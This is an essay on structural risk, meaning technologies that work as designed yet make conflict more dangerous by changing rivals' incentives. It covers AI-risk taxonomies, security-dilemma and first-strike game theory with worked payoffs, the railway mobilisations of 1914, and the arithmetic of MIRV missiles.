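# When a technology works as designed and still makes conflict more dangerous

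## How a working system can cause harm

The strategic effects of a technology are the changes in what other actors choose to do because it exists, or because they expect it to exist soon. A state that learns that a rival can track its missile submarines may raise the alert level of its forces, build more missiles, or decide to fire early in a crisis. This can happen even if the tracking system works as designed and nobody steals or misuses it. Strategists have studied such effects since the 1950s, mostly those of nuclear weapons, and some historians have made a similar argument about the railways of 1914. Researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject in the late 2010s because some of the dangers they were considering did not fit the usual categories of accident and misuse.

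A system's intended function is the task its makers built it to do. A capability success occurs when the system performs that function without malfunctioning or being used in a way its owner did not want, whether or not the outcome is good. For example, a surveillance system that finds every missile launcher it looks for is a capability success even if the launchers' owners respond by keeping them ready to fire within minutes.

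### Accident, misuse and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early technical research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse means using a system for unethical ends, such as faking a video of a politician.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the categories of misuse and accident both direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that went wrong. This leads to remedies such as more careful engineers, tighter access and punishment for the culprit. In many situations, they argued, the danger would have been about the same even if one person or company had behaved better, because everyone in that position faces the same incentives. They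 compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to look for the event that set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. AI might help a state analyze sensor data well enough to find missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A rival that fears for its weapons then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have made war more likely, even if neither side used it in the war itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. Their essay is short and relies on illustration, so it shows that this path to harm is possible but provides little evidence of how often it has occurred.

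Incentives can shape how AI systems are designed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tries to classify structural risks by what comes first in the causal chain. An existing social condition can lead to a dangerous use of AI, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it properly. The AI system can also start the chain, as when recommendation algorithms shift what people believe and how they vote. Kilian puts self-reinforcing loops in a separate category because they contribute to escalation. For example, distrust over autonomous weapons can drive rivals to build more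 of them. He concedes that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since each interaction sets off others.

By 2025 the idea had appeared in AI developers' safety plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented. The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment, on the grounds that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. AI evaluations, which developers usually run before release, also mostly omit such effects.

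Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that these categories are not very separate. They treat structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, so it is meaningless to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives. Krueger (2023) went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests a villain, while in the most likely story, fairly ordinary people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Several readers disputed his reading of "accident". One of them, Steven Byrnes, still agreed that the dichotomy fails, and gave the example of two countries at war that each direct an advanced AI to win, with the crossfire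 killing everybody. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and the countries are not necessarily bad actors.

The objection seems right, and it tells against any attempt to sort technologies into boxes. It has less force against a question about one particular chain of events. For that purpose a case qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The system did what its owner intended.
2. Another actor changed its behaviour because of the system, or because it expected the system to arrive.
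3. The harm came through that change.

The Uber crash fails this test because the car caused the harm directly. A bomb that kills the people its owner aimed it at also fails because, although the bomb worked, the deaths did not depend on anyone's response to it. A satellite network that exposes a rival's missile silos could lead the rival to adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. If a false alarm starts a war years later, the case passes the test even though the war began by accident, because the accident happened in the rival's system and the satellites were the reason the rival had adopted launch on warning.

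Evidence for the second condition is usually the hardest to find. Governments arm for several reasons at once, and a rival may have been planning its new missile anyway. Intentions can also be unclear. A weapon's owner may have wanted to frighten the rival somewhat, but not so much that the rival would shoot first.

### Why a rival reacts

The oldest explanation is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it this way: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone, but states have fewer harmless options and no authority above them to enforce promises. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

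Jervis found this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the two lines would roughly cancel out and the money would be wasted. The author recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

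The security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. Jervis separated two effects of an advantage for the attacker. If a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, arms races follow. If existing forces do better by attacking than by absorbing an attack, a crisis becomes dangerous because each side has a reason to strike first. A state that could not survive a surprise attack may have to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat instead of waiting to see what its rival does.

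The economist Thomas Schelling examined that second effect twenty years earlier in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). He pictured an armed householder and an armed burglar meeting at night. Each might be content to let the other go, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

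### A worked example

A small game shows how a new weapon can increase this fear. States A and B each choose to wait or strike without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented numbers that represent losses, with A's written first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −10, −6 |
| **A strikes** | −6, −10 | −9, −9 |

The striker loses 6 even when a first strike succeeds, because war is terrible. A side caught waiting loses 10, slightly more than the 9 each side loses when both strike.

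Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will strike. If A waits, it loses 10 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth −10*p*. If A strikes, it gets −9 with probability *p* and −6 with probability 1 − *p*:

−9*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = −6 − 3*p*

Striking is better when −6 − 3*p* > −10*p*, which simplifies to 7*p* > 6, or *p* > 6/7. A therefore has to be more than about 86% sure of an attack before striking makes sense, and the same is true for B.

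Now A acquires a weapon that destroys more of B's forces in a first strike. If A strikes while B waits, A loses only 2 and B loses 12. All the other payoffs stay the same. The table below shows the same calculation for this case and for the case in which B also acquires the weapon. In both cases, *p* is the chance that the rival strikes.

| Who has the weapon | Whose choice | Waiting is worth | Striking is worth | Striking is better when |
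|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A or B | −10*p* | −6 − 3*p* | 7*p* > 6, so *p* > 86% |
| A only | A | −10*p* | −2 − 7*p* | 3*p* > 2, so *p* > 67% |
| A only | B | −12*p* | −6 − 3*p* | 9*p* > 6, so *p* > 67% |
| Both | A or B | −12*p* | −2 − 7*p* | 5*p* > 2, so *p* > 40% |

A's threshold drops because A now loses less by striking. B's threshold also drops, even though B has acquired nothing, because waiting is now more dangerous for B. Both thresholds fall to 67% by coincidence. Once both have the weapon, a state can do better by striking even if it believes its rival probably won't.

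Schelling's general rule, given in a footnote, is that a side should strike when the odds of being attacked exceed the loss from striking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. Without the new weapon, those losses are 6 and 1, so the odds of an attack must exceed six to one. When both sides have the weapon, the losses are 2 and 3, so the odds need only exceed two to three.

Peace remains the best outcome for both states in every row. Even with its new weapon, A still prefers 0 to −2, so neither state has gained a motive for conquest. But the amount of suspicion it takes to start a war has changed.

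### Where the suspicion comes from

The example takes *p* as given. Schelling wanted to know whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's worry. His first model gave each player a known probability of attacking wrongly, through irrationality, misjudgement or a blunder. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. When that probability was 20% for each, holding back was worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both held back. At 80% each, holding back was worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attacked. The switch came at 50%, with no gradual build-up. If that is how rational states behave, a weapon that lowers the threshold may have no visible effect for decades, and a long peace is weak evidence that the weapon is harmless.

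When Schelling added imperfect warning systems to his model, each side's fear again amplified the other's. An operator can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid will rationally tune its system to miss fewer attacks. It then has more false alarms, any of which might lead it to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Its rival sees a greater danger and retunes its own system in response. Depending on the numbers, this cycle either settles down or keeps escalating. Schelling noted that even better equipment can make matters worse, because a system with fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity may produce more of them once both sides have adjusted their settings.

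The political scientist James Fearon doubted that fear of this kind explains much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he wrote that if both sides really like peace best, they should be able to coordinate by talking, and he found it far-fetched that two governments would fail to manage it. He cited Robert Powell, who had argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Schelling had conceded part of this. He wrote that two players who could check each other's understanding could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat, provided the basic risks were plain to both. That condition is hard to meet when a warning light is flashing and there are only minutes to decide.

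Fearon's own explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them would have reason to break it. He imagined two gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise. The worked example becomes a commitment problem if the weapon makes A's first strike worth +1 instead of −2. With B still unarmed, waiting is worth −10*p* to A and striking is worth 1 − 10*p*, so A does better by striking whatever it believes about B.

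Fearon explained this in terms of bargaining. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, and a settlement would give A the share *x*. A wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A keeps to the settlement only if *x* is more than *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B only if *x* is less than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that war costs each side 0.1. If A's chance of winning is 50% whoever attacks first, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 will hold. If the side that attacks first wins 60% of the time, both limits move to 0.5 and no share will hold.

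Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often so large that one side would want to attack however the quarrel was settled. Even in July 1914, he observed, leaders did not reason this way. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war harder to contain. This claim is more modest than Schelling's spiral and probably safer to apply to historical cases.

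Striking first to forestall a blow thought imminent is preemptive attack. Fearon considered preventive attack, which stops a rival from becoming stronger later, the more common motive. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is *p*<sub>1</sub> today and will rise to *p*<sub>2</sub> tomorrow. A may sincerely offer generous terms now, but it cannot bind itself to offer them again once it is stronger. B does better to fight today when

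δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the next period relative to the present one. In words, B attacks if its expected decline is large compared with what war would cost it. B need not expect A to attack later. It fears the peace it will have to accept. Nor does either side misread the other, so better intelligence would not help. Powell (2006) later showed that the same basic mechanism is at work in preventive war and in preemptive attacks that arise from first-strike advantages. For technology, the preventive version has an awkward implication: a capability can provoke an attack before anyone has built it.

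### When the effect is stabilising

All of these mechanisms can also make conflict less dangerous. Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressure to attack first, even in a crisis, and strategists usually hold that secure second-strike forces promote it. If both states in the worked example had weapons that survived any first strike, whoever struck would suffer full retaliation, and each side would lose 9 however the war began. Striking would then be worth −9 whatever the rival did, and waiting would be worth −9*p*. Waiting would be better unless an attack was certain, in which case the two would be equal.

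Ordinary intuitions about disarmament can be wrong. Schelling pointed out that the important number is how many missiles would survive an enemy's first strike, so a lower limit on the total is not automatically safer. He also thought a state might gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

Stability between nuclear forces does not rule out violence below the nuclear level. The escalation ladder is the range of steps between peace and all-out war, ordered by severity. Rivals who feel safe from the top step may fight more freely on the lower ones. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) see signs of this in Ukraine, where Russia and the West have done each other serious harm without using nuclear weapons.

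They expect newer technologies to reduce some dangers and increase others. AI that sorts intelligence well could help leaders recognise a false alarm, and satellites can give them more time. Accurate long-range conventional missiles give a government a non-nuclear option in a crisis. But combined with plentiful sensors and AI to process the data, the same missiles might destroy a rival's mobile nuclear launchers, which would give that rival a reason to fire first. Trinkunas and Lin report that the contributors to their collection are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term.

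## Railways and mobilisation in 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later, and within another week most of Europe's great powers were fighting. Russia supported Serbia, Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France was allied with Russia. A well-known explanation for why the war spread so quickly is that railways had made mobilisation so fast and rigid that leaders could not stop once they had begun. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this case to illustrate structural risk, while noting that historians still argue about it. The debate concerns both the railways and the generals' plans for using them.

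### An army on a timetable

Continental armies relied on reservists who lived at home in peacetime. To mobilise, a government called them up, sent them to depots for weapons and uniforms, and then moved the completed units to the frontier. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) reports that this system let armies multiply their strength in two weeks. Prussia had shown the advantage of this in 1870, when it assembled 462,000 soldiers on the French frontier against 270,000 French soldiers. *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* (Derrick) quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's estimate that a double-tracked line could carry at most 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 by 1914.

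Germany scheduled its trains in advance. The military timetable included 20,800 trains just to bring units up to strength, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, an online account of the German system. Civilian services stopped on the third day of mobilisation. From the evening of the fifth day until the fourteenth, more trains carried most of the army to its assembly areas. An army corps needed about 140 trains with 6,010 carriages and wagons, almost half of them for horses. At the usual rate of 20 trains a day, moving a corps took a week. Each day 563 trains crossed the Rhine, travelling at about 30 km an hour.

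Troops who guarded the frontier, the coast and the supply lines went first, then units that could mobilise unusually fast, then everyone else. A 1935 military abstract posted online by Raúl M describes tables that gave each division the time and place for boarding every train and the stops for watering animals. According to *Railroads Mobilization-4-*, a train could leave every 20 minutes on double track but only every 40 minutes on single track, which also had to carry returning trains. Sending one corps in a new direction would disrupt many others, because its wagons would not come back when and where the next corps needed them.

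Austria-Hungary and Russia mobilised more slowly than Germany. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, writes that Austria-Hungary could run 153 trains a day to its deployment zones, while Russia could run 260 or more. Austria-Hungary's large units would be ready only between the 15th and 18th day, and its planners expected Russia's lead to keep growing from about that point. But Russia had much greater distances to cover, and only 27% of its lines had double track, compared with 38% in Germany, according to Ham in *War by train timetable*.

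The German war plan, designed by General Alfred von Schlieffen, depended on Russia mobilising slowly. As Sass (2014) explains in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, it allowed six weeks to defeat France before the army turned east, on the assumption that Russia would need about that long to gather its troops. Any head start in Russia's mobilisation therefore left Germany less time to defeat France.

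The route west also ran through Liège, a Belgian fortress city and railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the Germans needed to capture intact. General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, thought they could do this only with a surprise attack immediately after the declaration of war. The plan required German troops to enter Luxembourg before dawn on the first day of mobilisation and to take Liège by the fourth day, so Germany had no plan for mobilising and then waiting.

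### From the Russian orders to the German declaration of war

Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russian ministers met on the next two days and decided to support Serbia even if that meant war. On the night of 25 July the army telegraphed orders for preliminary measures, which would make a later mobilisation faster. The government tried to keep these measures secret. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as evidence that the Russians knew the measures were risky. Berlin received its first reports within hours, and by the afternoon of 27 July German intelligence had concluded that Russia's preparations were under way. France had also begun preliminary measures.

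Van Evera collected what leaders said about delay during these days. Moltke warned that Germany's military situation was becoming less favourable "from day to day". The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. His Austrian counterpart feared that a late start would expose his troops to a full Russian offensive while they were still deploying.

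On 28 July, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Russia announced that it would mobilise the next day against Austria-Hungary alone. Russian officers told the civilian leaders only after this announcement that no plan for partial mobilisation existed. The chief of staff, General Yanushkevich, told the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that general mobilisation would be impossible once a partial one had begun. If Germany then joined the war, Russia's frontier with Germany would be open.

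News of Russia's partial mobilisation reached the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, on 29 July. At three o'clock the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise, because every hour of delay helped Russia.

In St Petersburg on 30 July, the agriculture minister warned that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe", and Yanushkevich said Russia might lose the war before it had begun to fight. Sazonov feared that Germany was already mobilising in secret and apparently hoped Russia could do the same. Tsar Nicholas II agreed to general mobilisation, and the order went out at six in the evening. The next morning the German ambassador astonished the foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation.

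Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11:45 that morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock. It sent Russia an ultimatum to stop its preparations. On 1 August Germany ordered full mobilisation and declared war on Russia. Bethmann Hollweg explained that falling behind would leave East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, at Russia's mercy. The Prussian war ministry was reportedly indignant that Germany had lost a day by not mobilising on 30 July.

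On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II asked Moltke whether the army could go east and fight only Russia. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that the attempt would produce a disorganised crowd of armed men without supplies. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* reports that the General Staff had stopped preparing alternative deployment plans in 1913. Bethmann Hollweg learned only that day how little room the schedule left for diplomacy. German troops entered Luxembourg the same day, and Germany declared war on France on 3 August.

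### The case for war by timetable

The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the war had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". According to Derrick, Taylor argued that armies of millions could move only by rail and that nobody could improvise a railway plan. A government that paused halfway through mobilisation would throw its own army into confusion and might lose an opportunity for good. What Moltke and Yanushkevich told their civilian leaders fits this account well.

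A day's delay in mobilising was catastrophic only if the enemy could use it to conquer territory. Machine guns, barbed wire and the railways themselves had strengthened the defence, but Van Evera argues that European leaders thought the enemy could do so because of a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short.

The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that faster-firing guns favour the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. His subtraction is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and he ignored that defenders can shoot from trenches at men in the open.

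In Van Evera's view, leaders who understood the strength of the defence could have let a rival mobilise first. Joffre would not have expected to lose miles of France for each day of delay, and Germany would have had less reason to rush to attack Liège. The danger came from railways combined with the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. In terms of the earlier worked example, that belief made waiting look more harmful than it was.

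Governments usually detected signs of a rival's major mobilisation steps within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera therefore estimates that a state could gain at most about two to four days by going first, and he concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". He infers motives mainly from scattered remarks, some of which conflict. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner, but at other times he favoured preemption.

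Van Evera also thinks other writers have exaggerated the role of Russia's rigid mobilisation plans. Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew about the general one. If so, a workable Russian plan for mobilising only against Austria-Hungary might not have kept Germany out of the war.

### The reply: leaders knew the risks

Trachtenberg suspects that the timetable story appeals partly because it excuses politicians. Russian leaders understood that Germany's plan depended on mobilising faster than Russia, so they knew that early preparations could provoke a German response. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended using "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 30 July 1914 the French advised Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. The head of the Russian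 army's mobilisation section later wrote that the decisions of 24 July had already settled the matter, though Trachtenberg thinks this is perhaps too extreme.

Trachtenberg accepts much of the older argument. In the last days of July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, offered to help Austria-Hungary obtain satisfaction from Serbia, and Trachtenberg agrees that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that would normally have led to a settlement. However, the powers had started to negotiate seriously only because mobilisation had made the danger of war real. Bethmann Hollweg's telegram at three in the morning was a response to Russian mobilisation. The measures that persuade a rival to compromise can also convince it that war is coming and that it should fight now.

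This is a strong objection to any account that treats military schedules as an outside force acting on politics. It is a weaker objection to the claim that mobilisation made bargaining more dangerous, because leaders can knowingly choose a risk and still have less time to reconsider than they expected.

Other historians put more weight on what Germany wanted. In a response to Trachtenberg, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia, because it might be the last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. On that view, the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes a more hesitant policy, in which Bethmann Hollweg backed a local war against Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger one, hoping to split the powers allied against Germany. Russia's general mobilisation helped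 to defeat that gamble. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), gives Russia a larger share of the responsibility and argues that its measures of 24 and 25 July made a general war much more likely.

### What the railways imposed and what the plans imposed

The railways could not deliver an army of millions to a frontier overnight, and nobody could redirect thousands of trains without losing days. But they did not require Germany to attack as soon as it mobilised, to invade Belgium in a dispute over Serbia, or to capture Liège within four days. Moltke's uncle, who had held the same post until 1888, had planned to defend in the west and make a limited attack in the east. If the General Staff had kept an eastern deployment plan up to date after 1913, the Kaiser could have had an alternative that used the same trains. That plan would still have risked a French attack from behind, which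 was one of the planners' reasons for striking France first.

The same applies to Russia. Van Evera infers that its officers had prepared no plan for partial mobilisation because they thought one would be dangerous, and some evidence suggests that they exaggerated the technical difficulties to ministers. The railways made it hard to improvise a mobilisation, but the generals had chosen which plans to prepare in advance.

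The case clearly meets the first condition of the three-part test, that the system did what its owner intended. A HistoryNet account describes millions of men reporting for duty and boarding trains with a "remarkable absence of confusion". It is less clear that another actor changed its behaviour because of the railways. Russia mobilised partly because it feared Germany's speed, and Germany attacked partly because it feared losing its lead. If those fears were decisive, the railways caused harm through them and the case passes the test. If Copeland is right, Germany would probably have fought anyway, and the timetables mainly affected when the war began and how quickly it spread.

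The evidence is better that German leaders reacted to railways Russia had not finished building. In June 1914 the Kaiser reportedly saw Russia's railway construction as preparation for a war that could start in 1916, and wondered whether it would be better to attack than to wait. Bethmann Hollweg said on 7 July that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had completed its strategic lines in Poland. During the war he admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". These remarks fit Fearon's account of preventive war.

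Even here the railways were only part of the threat. Russia also planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% over four years and to build a Baltic fleet. Some historians, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that Bethmann Hollweg was thinking in terms of preventive war at all. Mitchell (1992) studied the longer railway rivalry between France and Germany in *The Great Train Race* and concluded, consistent with this evidence, that railways may not have led directly to war but did increase the pace of international competition.

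## Multiple-warhead missiles and the value of striking first

Van Evera estimates that a country that mobilised first in 1914 gained two to four days at most. A country that fires nuclear missiles first could gain more, because it might destroy its enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. How many it can destroy depends partly on how many warheads each of its own missiles carries. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each hit a different target. The Soviet Union followed within about five years, and American officials came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most of theirs in a surprise attack.

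### How one missile hits several targets

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its main engines for the first few minutes of a roughly half-hour flight, then coasts through space. A MIRVed missile has a small extra stage, called the bus, that carries the warheads, a guidance computer and small thrusters. After the main engines burn out, the bus separates, points itself in the right direction, adjusts its speed and releases the first warhead, which falls towards its target without power. The bus then moves to a slightly different path and releases the second, and so on. The targets can be far apart, within the limits of the bus's fuel. An older and simpler design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), scattered its warheads around a single target.

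The bus can also make a missile more accurate by correcting errors left over from the main engines. TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* reports that an official at Northrop Grumman, which is building the next American ICBM, the Sentinel, credits the missile's liquid-fuelled bus with much of its precision. During the Cold War, star-tracking sensors, better nose-cone materials and satellites that mapped variations in the Earth's gravity also improved accuracy.

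The United States first flight-tested a MIRVed missile on 16 August 1968. It deployed the three-warhead Minuteman III in underground silos in 1970 and the Poseidon on submarines in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVed ICBMs in 1974 or 1975, depending on the source, and MIRVed submarine missiles in 1978.

### More targets or better defences

A common explanation for MIRVs is that the United States needed them to get past Soviet missile defences. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and enough warheads would exhaust its interceptors. Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, an archival history of the arms talks, that the Moscow sites triggered the American programme.

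Pentagon testimony suggests a different origin. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told Congress in 1968 that planners in 1961 and 1962 had identified more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload would let them cover the list with fewer missiles. They realised afterwards that the same design would work against defences. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's first defence secretary, testified that Congress had started funding the work before anyone knew about the Moscow system.

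Officials also found MIRVs useful in their own disputes. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, was resisting the generals' demands for more missiles and an American ABM system. MIRVs helped him resist both, since they added warheads without adding missiles and made defences look unworkable. In 1974 a later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a senator that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no ABM system. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon collected many of these statements in *Why MIRV?* and found that advocates often contradicted one another and sometimes themselves.

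Two facts suggest that the main purpose of MIRVs was target coverage. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1969 that MRVs could already counter a defence, while aiming warheads separately was useful against dispersed targets. The United States also kept its MIRVs when a 1972 treaty restricted each side to two small ABM sites. Missile defence probably helped the programme win support, but the programme did not depend on it.

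### The arithmetic of a first strike

Strategists call an attack on an opponent's weapons, as opposed to its cities or industry, counterforce. Silos are hard counterforce targets because only a very close nuclear explosion will destroy one. A warhead's chance of success depends on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the target. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half of all warheads would land. If misses follow a normal distribution, equally spread in every direction, the probability that one warhead destroys its target is

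*P* = 1 − 0.5<sup>(LR/CEP)²</sup>

When the two distances are equal, *P* is 50%, as the definition of CEP requires. Halving the CEP raises *P* to 94%.

Desmond Ball, a scholar of nuclear strategy, calculated in 1977 that a 50-kiloton warhead with a CEP of about an eighth of a mile had a 62% chance of destroying a target built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. The formula gives the same answer if the lethal radius is about 0.15 miles. Ball's figure for three such warheads was 95%. Each has a 38% chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.38³, or about 5.5%. This assumes that the failures are independent, and the 95% figure would be too high if, for example, all three warheads shared the same guidance error.

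Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. In 1967 the Pentagon official Paul Nitze compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single ten-megaton warhead. Together, the ten small warheads had a twentieth of the yield but would destroy 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. Soviet accuracy improved quickly over the following decade. *The Origin of MIRV* lists a CEP of 0.23 nautical miles for the first MIRVed version of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and 0.14 for a later version. A warhead with an even chance of destroying a silo at the earlier accuracy would have an 85% chance at the later one.

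A country can respond by strengthening its silos. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, Soviet silos built in the early 1970s could withstand about 300 pounds per square inch, and the next generation perhaps 2,500. Because a warhead's lethal radius is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the silo's hardness, this would cut Ball's 62% to about 21%.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and every warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. The defender does not fire before the attack arrives, and neither side has submarines or bombers. With one warhead per missile, the attacker has to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy about 800 silos. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using 200 missiles. Each silo then has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving, so about 960 are destroyed. The table adds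 a case with three warheads per missile, the number on the original Minuteman III.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left | Defender's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 667 | 960 | 333 | 40 | 120 |
| 10 | 200 | 960 | 800 | 40 | 400 |

The two sides start out equal in every row. With single warheads, the attacker uses up its missiles faster than it destroys the defender's, so it ends up with fewer missiles than the defender. With ten warheads, each missile it fires destroys almost five of the defender's. In the two-state game, this makes striking first look better and waiting look worse to both sides.

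The attacker would keep its advantage even if some warheads failed. One explosion may destroy or deflect another warhead arriving nearby, which planners call fratricide. If the second warhead at every silo failed this way, the attacker would still have 800 missiles to the other side's 200. If there were no fratricide but each warhead had only a 50% chance of destroying its silo, the attacker would have 800 to 250.

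### The decision not to seek a ban

Satellites and radars could detect MIRV flight tests. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell how many warheads a deployed missile carried without inspecting it, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory. A ban therefore had to come before testing was finished. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles in seven flights and planned 21 more over the following year.

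In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on MIRV testing. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, advised against it because it would limit the president's options. Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and would lead the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), had a broader plan called "Stop-Where-We-Are". It would have frozen the number of ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and ABM systems. Smith argued that without a Soviet ABM system, the main public reason for American MIRVs would disappear.

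Smith's agency also predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. According to a memo to Kissinger that June, 400 SS-9s could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force. Even some of Kissinger's staff came to support the plan for a moratorium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it implied trust in an unpredictable adversary, and Nixon refused to let Smith present the plan to the Soviet delegation.

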